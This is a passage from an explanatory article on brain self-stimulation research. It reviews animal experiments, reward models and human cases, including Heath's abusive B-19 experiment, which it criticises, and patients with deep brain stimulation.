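| Yang and colleagues, first group | Light to dopamine neurons | 19 of 38 |
| Same study, before quieting the colliculus | Light to dopamine neurons | 6 of 20 |
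| Same study, before exciting the colliculus | Light to dopamine neurons | 12 of 24 |

Some of this variation may come from the method. All three studies used software that groups mice by how similarly they behave, so the percentages depend partly on where the software divides the groups. The box also held no food or other reward, so all of the mice were choosing between stimulation with occasional shocks and no stimulation.

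Even so, the experiments with light show that a mouse can work hard for stimulation and still give it up when it starts to hurt, unlike the picture of a rat enslaved by its electrode. Researchers could switch mice from giving up to persisting through pain, or the reverse, by altering circuits other than the dopamine neurons the mice were stimulating. These changes did not affect the mice's appetite for painless stimulation.

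## What limited self-stimulation in animals?

Some of the Geneva mice quit because the experimenters added shocks. Animals also slowed down or stopped without punishment because they had just eaten, a burst of stimulation had gone on too long, the current had been off for a few minutes, or the next burst took too much time to get. None of these limits worked in every animal or at every electrode site.

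### Hunger, thirst and hormones

Food loses its appeal as an animal fills up. If an electrode stimulates cells that normally respond to food, the appeal of the current might also rise and fall with hunger. Olds checked this by testing rats when they were hungry one day and full the next, raising the current every eight minutes. Many rats pressed faster when hungry, but only within a limited range of currents. At 10 microamperes, one rat pressed three times as much when hungry as when full, but it showed no difference at any other level.

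The further the electrode was from one point in the posterior hypothalamus, the more current Olds needed to see an effect of hunger. He inferred that a small food-related reward area lay at that point, packed among reward cells that hunger did not affect. Hunger made no difference in the part of the anterior hypothalamus that he explored.

Margules and Olds (1962), in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, found that every rat that ate when the experimenters turned on the current also pressed at a high rate to get it, and that food deprivation often greatly increased that rate. In the same year, Hoebel and Teitelbaum fed hungry rats through a tube mid-session, and the rats immediately pressed less. Panksepp (1967), in *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior*, reports Hoebel and Teitelbaum's explanation that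 a meal activates the ventromedial nucleus, a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus, which then inhibits the lateral hypothalamus. When they anaesthetised the ventromedial nucleus, the rats immediately pressed more.

Panksepp ran a similar test on four rats. Every fifth press for stimulation also sent a small squirt of fluid straight into the rat's stomach. Two of the rats stopped pressing, went to the far end of the box and crouched there. The one that had been eating freely first stopped after 9 millilitres of milk, and the one that was short of food stopped after 22. A few free bursts of stimulation got them pressing again at their old speed, but they quit sooner each time.

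The other two rats kept pressing. One took in 59 millilitres of concentrated sugar solution, which raised its weight by 21%, and was still pressing when Panksepp ended the session to try to save it. He found it dead the next morning, possibly because the sugar had drawn water out of its tissues. This is closer than anything in Olds's reports to the popular story of the rat that presses until it dies. But this rat was overfull, not starving, and it died after Panksepp had connected its lever to a pump that fed its stomach. He never confirmed where the four electrodes lay, so his results can't link the difference between the rats to particular sites.

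Experiments on monkeys give better evidence about how the electrode's site matters. In *Neurophysiological analysis of brain-stimulation reward in the monkey* (1980), Rolls, Burton and Mora fed squirrel monkeys glucose solution until they were full. With an electrode in or near the lateral hypothalamus, the full monkeys sometimes pressed less and needed a stronger current to keep going. When the electrode was in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain area that receives dopamine fibres, feeding made no difference. They also recorded from 764 hypothalamic neurons that rewarding stimulation activated. Of these, 104 responded to the sight or taste of food, but only when the monkey was hungry. A current that works partly through such neurons could plausibly lose some of its effect after a meal.

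Thirst and testosterone, like hunger, can also affect self-stimulation. Panksepp cites work by Joseph Brady in which rats with certain septal electrodes pressed only when they were short of water and stopped abruptly once they had drunk enough. Olds found an equally sharp effect of testosterone in a castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus. The rat pressed for 15 microamperes when its blood testosterone was high, but would not press even for 55 when it was low. Across 16 rats, testosterone tended to reduce pressing at sites where hunger increased it, and to increase pressing at sites where hunger reduced it.

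In all of these experiments, pressing changed because food, water or a hormone changed the animal's condition. The stimulation itself did not meet the animal's need the way eating satisfies hunger, so a hungry rat that presses for an hour is still hungry afterwards. Hunger can therefore limit self-stimulation only at a site that is sensitive to it, and only if the animal also eats.

### Bursts that go on too long

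Gordon Bower and Neal Miller reported in 1958 that some rats would press a bar to turn on a current in the medial forebrain bundle and then turn a wheel to switch it off. Stimulation through the same electrode seemed to be both rewarding and punishing. One explanation is that the stimulation is pleasant or attractive at first, but something unpleasant builds up as it continues.

A current can also become unpleasant because it is too strong. When Olds increased the current in the middle hypothalamus, pressing rose, dipped and rose again. He thought the dip came when the current spread into punishing tissue among the rewarding cells.

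Longer bursts can also have a milder drawback. *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (Breton, Mullett and colleagues, 2013) compared quarter-second and one-second bursts in six rats. Even under the best conditions, all six spent a smaller share of their time working for the longer bursts. The drop was usually below 10%, but it reached 27% in one rat. Longer bursts tended to disrupt the rats' movements more, so the drop may have had little to do with aversion.

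*At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act* (Hernandez, Breton and colleagues, 2010) also explains that once a burst of stimulation passes a critical duration, making it longer doesn't make it more valuable to the rat. The rat seems to remember the peak of the effect.

This kind of aversion limits the length of each burst but not the number of bursts. Bower and Miller's rats could turn the current off and then on again, and the mice in Rossi and colleagues' experiment that learned to hold the lever for less time kept returning to it. Most of the equipment in these experiments also ended each burst automatically, often after half a second, so many of the animals never experienced longer bursts, which they might have found aversive.

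### Animals that stop and need a restart

An animal that has been pressing rapidly may stop within minutes after the current is turned off, and it may not start again by itself when the current returns. Experimenters often restart it by giving a few bursts of stimulation without requiring a press, which they call priming.

In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014), mice pressed to deliver light to dopamine neurons in the VTA. They made more than 200 presses in five minutes. Once the light had been off for five minutes, they made fewer than 50 presses in the next five minutes. After five free bursts of light, one per second, they pressed at almost their original rate again.

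When the mice had to wait one second after each burst of light before they could earn another, they pressed less, and with a wait of three or ten seconds they pressed little more than when pressing earned no light. Ilango and colleagues also trained six mice to press 15 times for each food pellet. The mice sped up enough to earn about as many pellets as when each press earned one. When the same mice had to press 15 times for each burst of light, they pressed far less, and four sessions of practice didn't help.

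Half a century earlier, J. A. Deutsch had explained such behaviour by proposing that each burst both rewards the press that produced it and creates a drive to press again, which fades quickly. If so, pressing should die out as time passes since the last burst, regardless of how many unrewarded presses the animal makes. In 1962 Howarth and Deutsch reported that the habit did weaken with time, even when the rats were not pressing. C. R. Gallistel and colleagues later distinguished a temporary effect of a rewarding burst, which energises the animal, from a lasting one, which it remembers.

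Olds's maze rats ran for the pedal 24 hours after their last burst of stimulation, so the temporary drive can't be all that sustained self-stimulation. If it were, any pause would have ended the behavior. But Panksepp points to a trace of priming in the same data. The rats running for stimulation were slower on the first run of each day than on the last run of the day before, while the rats running for food had improved overnight.

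Some of the difference between brain stimulation and food may come from how experimenters deliver the food. A rat that presses for a pellet has to go and collect it, whereas the current arrives the moment the rat presses. Panksepp removed the need to collect the food by pumping chocolate milk directly into rats' mouths as they pressed. These rats learned to press in 1 to 3.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 35 minutes for rats that had to get the same milk from a dipper. The rats that received milk directly also bit the bar and became agitated, much like rats working for stimulation.

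But immediate delivery didn't make them quit faster. When the milk stopped, hungry rats that had received it in the mouth pressed about as long as hungry rats that had used the dipper. Hunger mattered much more. In the 15 minutes after the milk stopped, rats on restricted food pressed an average of 149 times, compared with 56 for rats that could eat freely. After two free squirts of milk, the rat returned to the bar within a minute in 10 of 13 tests. Quick quitting and priming therefore occur with an appetising food that the animal doesn't need, as well as with electrodes.

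The comparison that Ilango and colleagues made between pellets and light is weaker because their mice were on restricted food when they worked for pellets but could eat freely when they worked for light. The difference in hunger may explain some of the gap between the two rewards.

Training also explains some of it. Panksepp describes experiments by L. J. Herberg in which rats quit quickly, partly because they had received a long, unvarying run of rewards. They also gave up sooner each time the current was shut off. The size of the reward may also matter. In 1965 Pliskoff, Wright and Hawkins gave rats a lever that only brought out a second lever, which delivered a burst of stimulation with every press. The rats would press the first lever 200 times to get the second, and they kept working even when the second lever appeared only once every half hour. A single burst, by contrast, may be too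 small a reward for 15 presses.

Rossi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their mice kept up the amount of light they received when each burst required five presses instead of one, but each burst lasted five seconds, compared with about 0.6 seconds in Ilango and colleagues' 15-press test. Ilango and colleagues also found that a one-second wait reduced self-stimulation less when the trains of pulses were longer.

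### What a burst is worth and what it costs

Press counts can't separate how good a burst is from how hard it is to get, so Peter Shizgal's laboratory at Concordia University in Montreal changed the task. To earn one burst, the rat must hold down a lever for a set total time, which the researchers call the *price*. The clock pauses whenever the rat lets go. Each trial lasts 25 times the price, so the rat earns about 25 bursts if it never lets go and fewer if it stops to groom, rest or explore.

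The researchers vary the strength of the stimulation and how much work the rat must do to earn it, then measure the share of time the rat spends working. They plot this share against both variables and call the resulting surface the *reward mountain*. It has a high plateau where stimulation is strong and takes little work to earn, and it slopes down as stimulation becomes weaker or takes more work.

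Strength has a ceiling. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, cite experiments by Simmons and Gallistel in which the rewarding effect levelled off as the pulses came faster, even though the stimulated neurons could still fire faster. The model describes this with the formula

I = F^g / (F^g + H^g),

where I is the intensity of the reward, F is the number of pulses per second, H is the number that gives half the maximum intensity, and g sets how steeply intensity grows. However large F becomes, I never exceeds 1. The neurons have a limit of their own as well, and Breton and colleagues put it at roughly 340 firings per second.

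The rat's payoff from working is U = I / P, the intensity divided by the price. The share of time it spends working is

T = U^a / (U^a + E^a),

where E is the value of everything else the rat could do in the box, and a sets how sharply the rat responds to a difference between the two. Breton and colleagues write the equation with a "half-time price" in place of E. This is the price at which the rat gives half its time to the strongest stimulation, and it equals 1/E. Their version also allows for rats that never work all the time or never stop completely, which the simpler formula here leaves out.

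Suppose that the stimulation is as strong as it can be, so I = 1, and that E = 0.1 and a = 2. At a price of 4 seconds, U is 0.25, and the rat works 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.01) of the time, or about 86%. At 10 seconds it works half the time, and at 20 seconds a fifth. The numbers are only illustrative, but they make it easy to see what happens when the alternatives get better or worse:

| Value of other activities (E) | Price 4 s | Price 10 s | Price 20 s |
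|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 20% | 6% |

In the top row, the rat has almost nothing else worth doing, and it spends most of its time working for stimulation even when the work required is greatest. Conditions in the early experiments, with one pedal in a small bare box, were probably similar. A high rate of pressing in such a box is partly due to the lack of alternatives.

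*Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* explains that stronger stimulation can offset an increase in the work time required for each reward. In the paper's example, when a reward requires 10 seconds of work, raising its intensity from 0.5 to 1 increases the share of time the rat spends working from 20% to 50%. But this works only until the reward's intensity reaches its maximum. If a reward requires 20 seconds of work and the payoff from other activities (E) is 0.1, the rat would work at most 20% of the time, however strong the current.

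Real rats differ a lot in how long they will hold a lever for stimulation. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in seven rats and measured the required hold time at which each rat spent half its time working. It ranged from about 5 seconds to about 51, with a median of about 12. This is hard to reconcile with the mice that gave up over a three-second wait, since both groups were working for light to midbrain dopamine neurons. One difference is that holding the lever always brought a rat closer to its next burst, while pressing during the wait earned a mouse nothing. Whatever the reason, a delay of a few seconds does not always stop this kind of self-stimulation.

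Drugs can change how much an animal will work for electrical brain stimulation. When Hernandez and colleagues gave rats cocaine, the amount of work the rats would do for stimulation rose two- to fourfold. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues gave seven rats a drug that blocks the removal of dopamine, and measured the work requirement at which each rat spent half its time working for stimulation. The drug raised that requirement in all seven rats and roughly doubled it in one.

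Uncertainty limited self-stimulation. In *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking*, Breton, Conover and Shizgal (2014) sometimes gave rats only a 75% or 50% chance of receiving a burst after they had worked for the full required time. The rats behaved roughly as the formula predicts if U is multiplied by the probability of receiving the burst. In the example, a 50% chance of a burst after 10 seconds of work has the same effect as a certain burst after 20 seconds.

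The evidence for one of the model's predictions is mixed. Longer bursts should reduce the strength of stimulation a rat needs, but not change how much work it will do for the strongest stimulation. In their 2013 study, Breton and colleagues found the first effect in all six rats, but in three of them longer bursts also increased the amount of work the rat would do. The researchers suggest that some electrodes activate two reward circuits that add up the signal at different speeds. That would complicate the account of how intensity grows, but the trade-off between intensity and work would remain.

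The formula does not depend on how much stimulation the rat has already had. This would be a serious mistake for food, because the tenth pellet is worth less to the rat than the first. It seems about right for hypothalamic stimulation, as the endurance of Olds's rats with hypothalamic electrodes suggests. So requiring more work for each stimulation can reduce the time a rat spends working, but if the rat is willing to do that work, satiation gives it no reason to stop.

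### Something better to do

In the reward-mountain experiments, "everything else" meant grooming, resting and exploring a test box. A more attractive alternative should raise E and draw the rat away from the lever. The choice experiments with food and water suggest that this can happen, since half of Rossi and Stutz's rats kept eating and drinking. But none of these studies offered alternatives such as the company of another rat.

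Drug researchers have run that kind of test. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug, such as methamphetamine or heroin, and time with another rat. The rats, including those that had met criteria for addiction-like behaviour, chose company so consistently that they largely stopped taking the drug. The effect weakened when the experimenters delayed or punished the social reward. These results are a good reason to offer self-stimulating animals better alternatives, but we can't infer from them how many would accept, because a drug acts on reward circuits more slowly and for longer than a burst of current.

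### Stimulating less and not stimulating at all

Most of these limits affect how much an animal stimulates itself but don't make it stop. Aversion to long bursts shortens each one. With saturation, a stronger current eventually adds nothing. Requiring more work for each burst reduces the time an animal spends working, but in the formula that time never reaches zero. With E = 0.1 and a = 2, a rat that had to work 100 seconds for each burst would still spend about 1% of its time working. For most purposes that is as good as stopping, but the rat would work more again if the requirement fell.

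Fewer things stopped animals completely. Brady's rats quit when they were no longer thirsty, and Olds's castrated rat quit when its testosterone ran low. In both cases the animal's condition seems to have made the stimulation unrewarding at every current the experimenters tried. But both effects depended on where the electrode was. Many rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, and monkeys with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, kept stimulating themselves on a full stomach.

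Extinction can also bring pressing close to zero, and an animal that has stopped may leave a working lever alone for some time. But the animal still knows what the lever does, and a few free bursts of stimulation are enough to start it pressing again.

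## What did human patients do when they controlled the stimulator?

A few human patients have controlled their own brain stimulation. Unlike rats, human patients can explain why they press the switch and ask someone to take it away. However, all of these patients were ill, and the best-known case comes from an abusive experiment.

### Heath's first patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1949 and ran it until 1980. From 1950 he implanted electrodes in patients, most of whom came from the back wards of the state mental hospital, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. He left the electrodes in for a few days at first, and later for years. He thought schizophrenia was a disorder of emotion and hoped to treat it by stimulating brain areas involved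 in emotion. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that patients felt pleasure but that the treatment worked poorly. Complications such as infections and seizures were common early on.

Heath gave a few of these patients their own buttons, as the neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge recount in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. In 1963 he, Bishop and Elder published one such case in *Science*. The patient, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia, had electrodes in eight brain structures, including the septal area, the amygdala and the head of the caudate nucleus. The researchers had labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive". He could operate a lever and a button, each connected to one electrode, and the researchers changed the connections and the current during the experiment.

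This experiment was much like the animal experiments that inspired it. Like the rats, the man decided when to press, while the researchers decided what each press would do. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, use it as a clear example of mind control, which they define as deliberately changing a person's behaviour through brain stimulation without that person's consent. They point out that the researchers never say in their article that the man agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose.

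Heath also reported on two patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, published the same year. He concluded that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

In a passage in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, described two patients who match the pair in Heath's article. One had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator that could reach several points in his brain, with a counter that recorded how often he chose each one. He most often chose a point in the septal region. Stimulating it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. The other patient, who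 had epilepsy, enjoyed septal stimulation too.

The man with narcolepsy may have pressed because it felt good, because he was trying to reach an orgasm that never came, or because it kept him awake. We can't tell which from the number of presses, just as we can't tell from press counts alone why rats press.

Heath's conclusion is more credible because it went against his usual view. Kringelbach and Berridge note that he generally insisted that stimulating these regions produced intense pleasure. In 1964 he reported that septal stimulation had caused some degree of sexual arousal in 54 patients, though never an orgasm. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* cites this figure and adds that researchers disagree about whether such stimulation gave patients pleasure or only made them crave more of it.

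Heath also used "septal region" broadly, to include the septal nuclei and several other structures at the base of the forebrain, including part of the ventral striatum. The electrode in a "septal" patient at Tulane therefore may not have been in the same place as the electrode in one of Olds's septal rats.

### Patient B-19

Heath's most famous patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man. Moan and Heath (1972) report in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that he had temporal lobe epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly for chronic suicidal depression. He also had a history of drug abuse and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part.

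Heath placed electrodes in several regions of B-19's brain and, for limited periods, let him stimulate those regions by pressing buttons. B-19 soon began obsessively pressing the button for the septal region.

Accounts differ on how often B-19 pressed the stimulator's button. Kringelbach and Berridge give about 1,500 presses in a single three-hour session, as does BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath*. Heath's own figures, which Scientific American quotes from his 1972 article *Pleasure and Brain Activity in Man*, are 1,200, 1,500 and 900 presses on three occasions. The familiar figure of 1,500 is therefore B-19's highest count, and his average across the three was 1,200.

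If all three sessions lasted three hours, he pressed between 300 and 500 times an hour, or once every 7 to 12 seconds. That is far below the 5,000 an hour that Olds often saw with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus. It is close to the rate of about 500 an hour at which Olds's rats levelled off with electrodes in the septal area, although the patient's electrodes may not have been in an equivalent place.

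Patient B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested each time the staff took the device away. Because the staff ended the sessions, we can't know how long he would have continued. Kringelbach and Berridge argue that his record shows that he wanted more stimulation rather than that he enjoyed it.

Heath and his colleague Charles Moan then used the stimulation to try to change B-19's sexual orientation. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual at the time classed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation". B-19 had never had sex with a woman and found the idea "repugnant". Heath showed him a heterosexual pornographic film and later paid a 21-year-old prostitute $50 to have sex with him in a blacked-out room. Wires ran from B-19's head to recording instruments next door, and Heath's team stimulated his septal region. Heath declared the experiment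 a success and said that B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman. A later review of Heath's work casts doubt on whether the change lasted.

This was abuse, even though B-19 had agreed to take part. He was in custody and suicidally depressed, so he was in a poor position to refuse, and the experiment was meant to eliminate his homosexuality, which needed no treatment.

The abuse also makes the evidence less reliable. Heath needed the stimulation to produce pleasure and arousal because he planned to use them to make B-19 attracted to women. B-19 depended on Heath for his care and had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. Elliot Valenstein, a neuropsychologist and one of Heath's main critics, accused him of working without proper controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". The counts of button presses are harder to distort than the descriptions of feelings,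 but Heath reported both.

Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that professional and popular accounts of the research were almost all admiring for nearly twenty years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s.

### A woman who tried to turn it up

The most detailed case of compulsive self-stimulation comes from a pain clinic. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in a part of her right thalamus that relays touch and other sensations from the body. Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button*, a popular retelling, traces her pain to a slipped disc. Drugs and surgery had not helped, and an earlier electrode had stopped working after about six months. The new one relieved the pain for a few months.

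Soon after the operation, the patient noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. According to the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, she heightened these sensations by running the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum amplitude, often adding short bursts at the maximum. The bursts aroused her but did not cause an orgasm.

At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. The fingertip she used to turn the dial developed a chronic sore. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally rapid heartbeat. Portenoy and colleagues found that while the stimulator was on, the left side of her body grew weak and lost feeling, and her verbal abilities declined. Over two years, her compulsive use became associated with attacks of anxiety, compulsive water drinking and almost complete inactivity.

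Even the maximum setting was not enough for her, and she often tampered with the device to try to raise the amplitude. Stein and Ray's rats could adjust the current with two levers and kept it within a fairly narrow range. Most of the other animals could not change how much stimulation a press delivered. Of all the patients in these reports, she came closest to what AI researchers call reward tampering, because she tried to alter the equipment that determined how much stimulation she could get.

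At times she also begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but after a short break she demanded it back. According to Chemical Mind, her family gave in when she had withdrawal symptoms. She could evidently foresee what she would do with the stimulator and wanted to prevent it, but limiting her access could only work if her family refused her when she changed her mind. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports that her family eventually pressed her to get help.

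Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes a potential for addiction to brain stimulation. One patient is enough to show that something can happen, but it is less clear how far she resembled other patients. She had severe chronic pain and, according to Chemical Mind, a history of alcohol abuse and a prescription for methadone, an opioid.

The site of her electrode is also a reason not to rely too much on maps of reward in the rat brain. Surgeons had chosen that site to treat pain, and it lay outside the sites where rats had pressed most. Koivuniemi and Otto note that doctors can't reliably predict how stimulation will affect a particular patient, so they have to watch the patient's behavior and listen to what the patient reports.

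### When the doctor sets the current

Most patients now have less control than she did. In modern deep brain stimulation, a battery-powered stimulator, typically implanted below the collarbone, continuously sends pulses through wires under the skin to electrodes in the brain. Specialists adjust the settings, so patients who want more stimulation usually have to ask for it.

A 33-year-old man in Tübingen, Germany, did ask. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and stimulation of his nucleus accumbens had relieved his symptoms fairly well. When his battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and had him rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus reports his answers:

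| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 V | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 V | 3 | 6 |
| 4 V | 10 | None |
| 5 V | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, the man said the stimulation felt like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, the ecstasy felt almost out of control and his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which kept his mood and anxiety at roughly normal levels and used less battery power.

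The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn it up. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall naturally. In a 2012 article about the case, he and two colleagues argued that doctors don't have to exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, and compared the stimulator to a pacemaker. The man went home at 3 volts. He later stopped coming to his check-ups, and the clinic lost track of him.

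This is weaker evidence of compulsion than popular accounts of "overdosing on happiness" might suggest. The man recognised that the highest setting was too much and asked for a modest increase rather than the maximum. But he had tried each setting only briefly and never controlled the dial himself. A patient who asks once for a little more might turn the stimulation up a little every day if he had a dial at home.

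The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys received a similar request from a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her compulsions had not improved, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she begged him to leave it there. He switched the device off, telling her that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy. In both cases the patient wanted to keep a good feeling and a doctor refused. Compulsive use must therefore be rare among such patients partly because of their doctors.

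Other patients dislike what stimulation does to their mood. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. His electrodes were in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating the disease's movement symptoms. After his doctors changed the settings to reduce a tremor, he became agitated and talkative and couldn't stop laughing. At home he acted impulsively, and in a restaurant he grabbed a waitress. He described "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do".

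The patient consulted a local neurologist instead of asking to keep the feeling. The neurologist changed the settings, and the symptoms went away. When his doctors later recreated the effect and filmed it, he felt ecstatic and paced the room, but he rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10. Coutinho and colleagues say that between 4% and 15% of Parkinson's patients with stimulation at this site experience such elevated moods. That range measures how often stimulation changes mood, and many of those patients may not have wanted more.

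Specialists disagree about the risk of addiction. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who helped pioneer brain stimulation for depression, targets an area she believes is overactive in depressed people. She told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system instead would make patients "demand more and more current". One of her patients, who had once had a drinking problem, went home after the operation and waited for euphoria, but never felt it.

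Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist at the University of Bonn, treats depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, where most of Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats had their electrodes. He told Nautilus that he and his colleagues had never seen hypomania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy, in these patients. At worst, too much current made patients feel a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

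Schläpfer's experience is reassuring about the treatment, but a doctor set the current for his patients. That makes them more like the rats in Rossi and Stutz's playback test, which got bursts without pressing for them and still worked for food, than like rats that controlled their own stimulation. To find out whether stimulation of the human bundle can become compulsive, a researcher would have to let patients control it.

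### Parkinson's patients with remote controls

Some Parkinson's patients have limited control over their stimulator. For *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Shahmoon, Smith and Jahanshahi (2019) interviewed ten men in London with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. All ten had a remote control for their stimulator, but some did not use it. Most had been confused about how to use it or how often. Men who had recently had the operation tended to avoid it, and a few gave it to their wives. One of them said his wife had asked the day before whether to turn it up, and he had told her no, he was all right.

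The men who used the remote most were generally those who needed it most. One, whom the researchers call Adam, turned the stimulation up or down depending on whether his medication was working. The medication had given him problems with impulse control. He said managing the stimulation himself had made him more stable. Another, Barry, found the remote a burden. He had stopped turning the stimulation down when it caused involuntary movements, because otherwise the remote would be in his hand "24/7".

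These men treated the remote as a medical tool and talked about it in terms of symptoms rather than pleasure. But their electrodes were placed to improve movement, and the stimulation may not have felt especially good. Shahmoon and colleagues were also studying life after surgery in general, so a man who used the remote for pleasure could have kept quiet about it.

Patients treated with brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease can come to like the stimulation itself. *Self‐stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, diDonato and colleagues, 2006) brought the problem to the attention of movement specialists. Mind Hacks describes a 2005 case report about a man with an electrode in his right subthalamic nucleus who discovered that switching the stimulator off and on gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and became quite fond of it. The two reports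 may concern the same patient, so counting them as separate cases would be unsafe.

He got the feeling from switching the device, while other patients with electrodes in the same nucleus leave theirs running all day. A steady current may be less tempting than one a patient can start at will. If so, doctors could reduce the risk by limiting how often a patient can switch the device, as well as how high the current can go.

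A patient can need more and more stimulation without craving it. Ciocca, Bocum and Tai (2020), in *“Motor” DDS*, report on two men with Parkinson's disease, aged 36 and 47, who needed repeated increases to keep moving well because their symptoms kept returning within weeks of each adjustment. Over 18 months, doctors raised the electrical energy going to the left side of the younger man's brain more than elevenfold, and to the right side about sixfold. Neither man sought excessive treatment in the way that some Parkinson's patients seek excessive medication, although both had a history of pathological gambling, which might have suggested a risk of misuse.

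According to the 2026 review *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, problems with gambling and similar behaviour in Parkinson's patients often improve after a stimulator is implanted, largely because patients can take less dopamine medication. New addictive behaviours sometimes appear, probably because an electrode is in the wrong place or the patient is still taking too much medication. These findings don't cover how patients use the stimulator itself, and a patient who stopped gambling could still overuse it.

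### How common is compulsive use?

Nobody can calculate a meaningful rate of compulsive self-stimulation from these cases. By the early 2010s more than 35,000 people had received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and other neurological disorders, and there are only a few detailed reports of compulsive use. But most of those patients had electrodes in circuits that control movement, and their doctors chose the settings, so they had little opportunity to become compulsive.

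Counting only patients who pressed a button themselves would make compulsive self-stimulation look far more common than it is. Heath gave buttons to a handful of patients, and the ones who pressed eagerly became famous. Doctors have more reason to publish a case in which a woman wears a sore into her finger than one in which a patient tries the button and loses interest. Other reports describe patients who stimulated themselves at maximum amplitude for entire days, sometimes until they had convulsions, but these are also cases that stood out.

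However, some compulsive use probably goes unreported, because patients may be embarrassed or afraid that a doctor will turn the current down. The Tübingen man disappeared from his clinic after it refused his request, and nobody there knows whether another doctor agreed to it.

The ten men in London are a better guide to ordinary patients, even though there are few of them. If none of them used his remote compulsively, and their experience was typical of patients with this treatment, the interviews make it unlikely that half of patients with remote controls become compulsive, but are compatible with a rate of one in five or close to zero. If half became compulsive, the chance of finding none among ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If a fifth did, it would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

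Even that estimate applies only to people with electrodes meant to improve movement. The evidence on people who can freely stimulate a strongly rewarding site consists of individual cases, so it can't be used to estimate what most people would do. The patients who pressed most also had serious problems beforehand. B-19 was suicidally depressed and had abused drugs, and the woman with the thalamic electrode had been in pain for years. Healthy people might or might not find stimulation easier to resist, and doctors have good reason not to implant electrodes in them to test this.

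## Which signal does stimulation change: pleasure, wanting or learning?

The woman with the thalamic electrode and the man in Tübingen both wanted more current, but they may not have had the same reason. A rat can't report why it presses a lever.

An animal may come back for more stimulation for three main reasons. The current may feel good, it may make the animal want more without feeling especially good, or it may act as a teaching signal that strengthens whatever the animal did just before. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the pleasure of a reward "liking" and its motivational pull "wanting". *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) treats liking, wanting and learning as separate components of reward with separate brain mechanisms. They normally occur together, since a person who enjoys a meal usually wants it again and learns where to get it. An electrode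 stimulates the brain directly, so it could trigger one component without the others.

### Does the current feel good?

Olds put "pleasure centers" in the titles of two articles, but he became less sure of the term. In his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that nobody had yet determined whether rewarding sites had anything like pleasure in common. Three years later the psychologist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine turns sights and tastes into pleasure. Wise had given up this view by the mid-1990s and later wrote that "pleasure is not a necessary correlate of dopamine elevations".

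Reactions to taste provide a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works. Newborn babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and grimace at bitter ones. Apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. A rat, for example, gapes and shakes its head when it tastes something bitter. These reactions change with hunger and learned aversions, so they are more than reflexes to a chemical on the tongue. Berridge and Kringelbach count them as signs of "liking", but leave open whether the animal consciously enjoys the taste.

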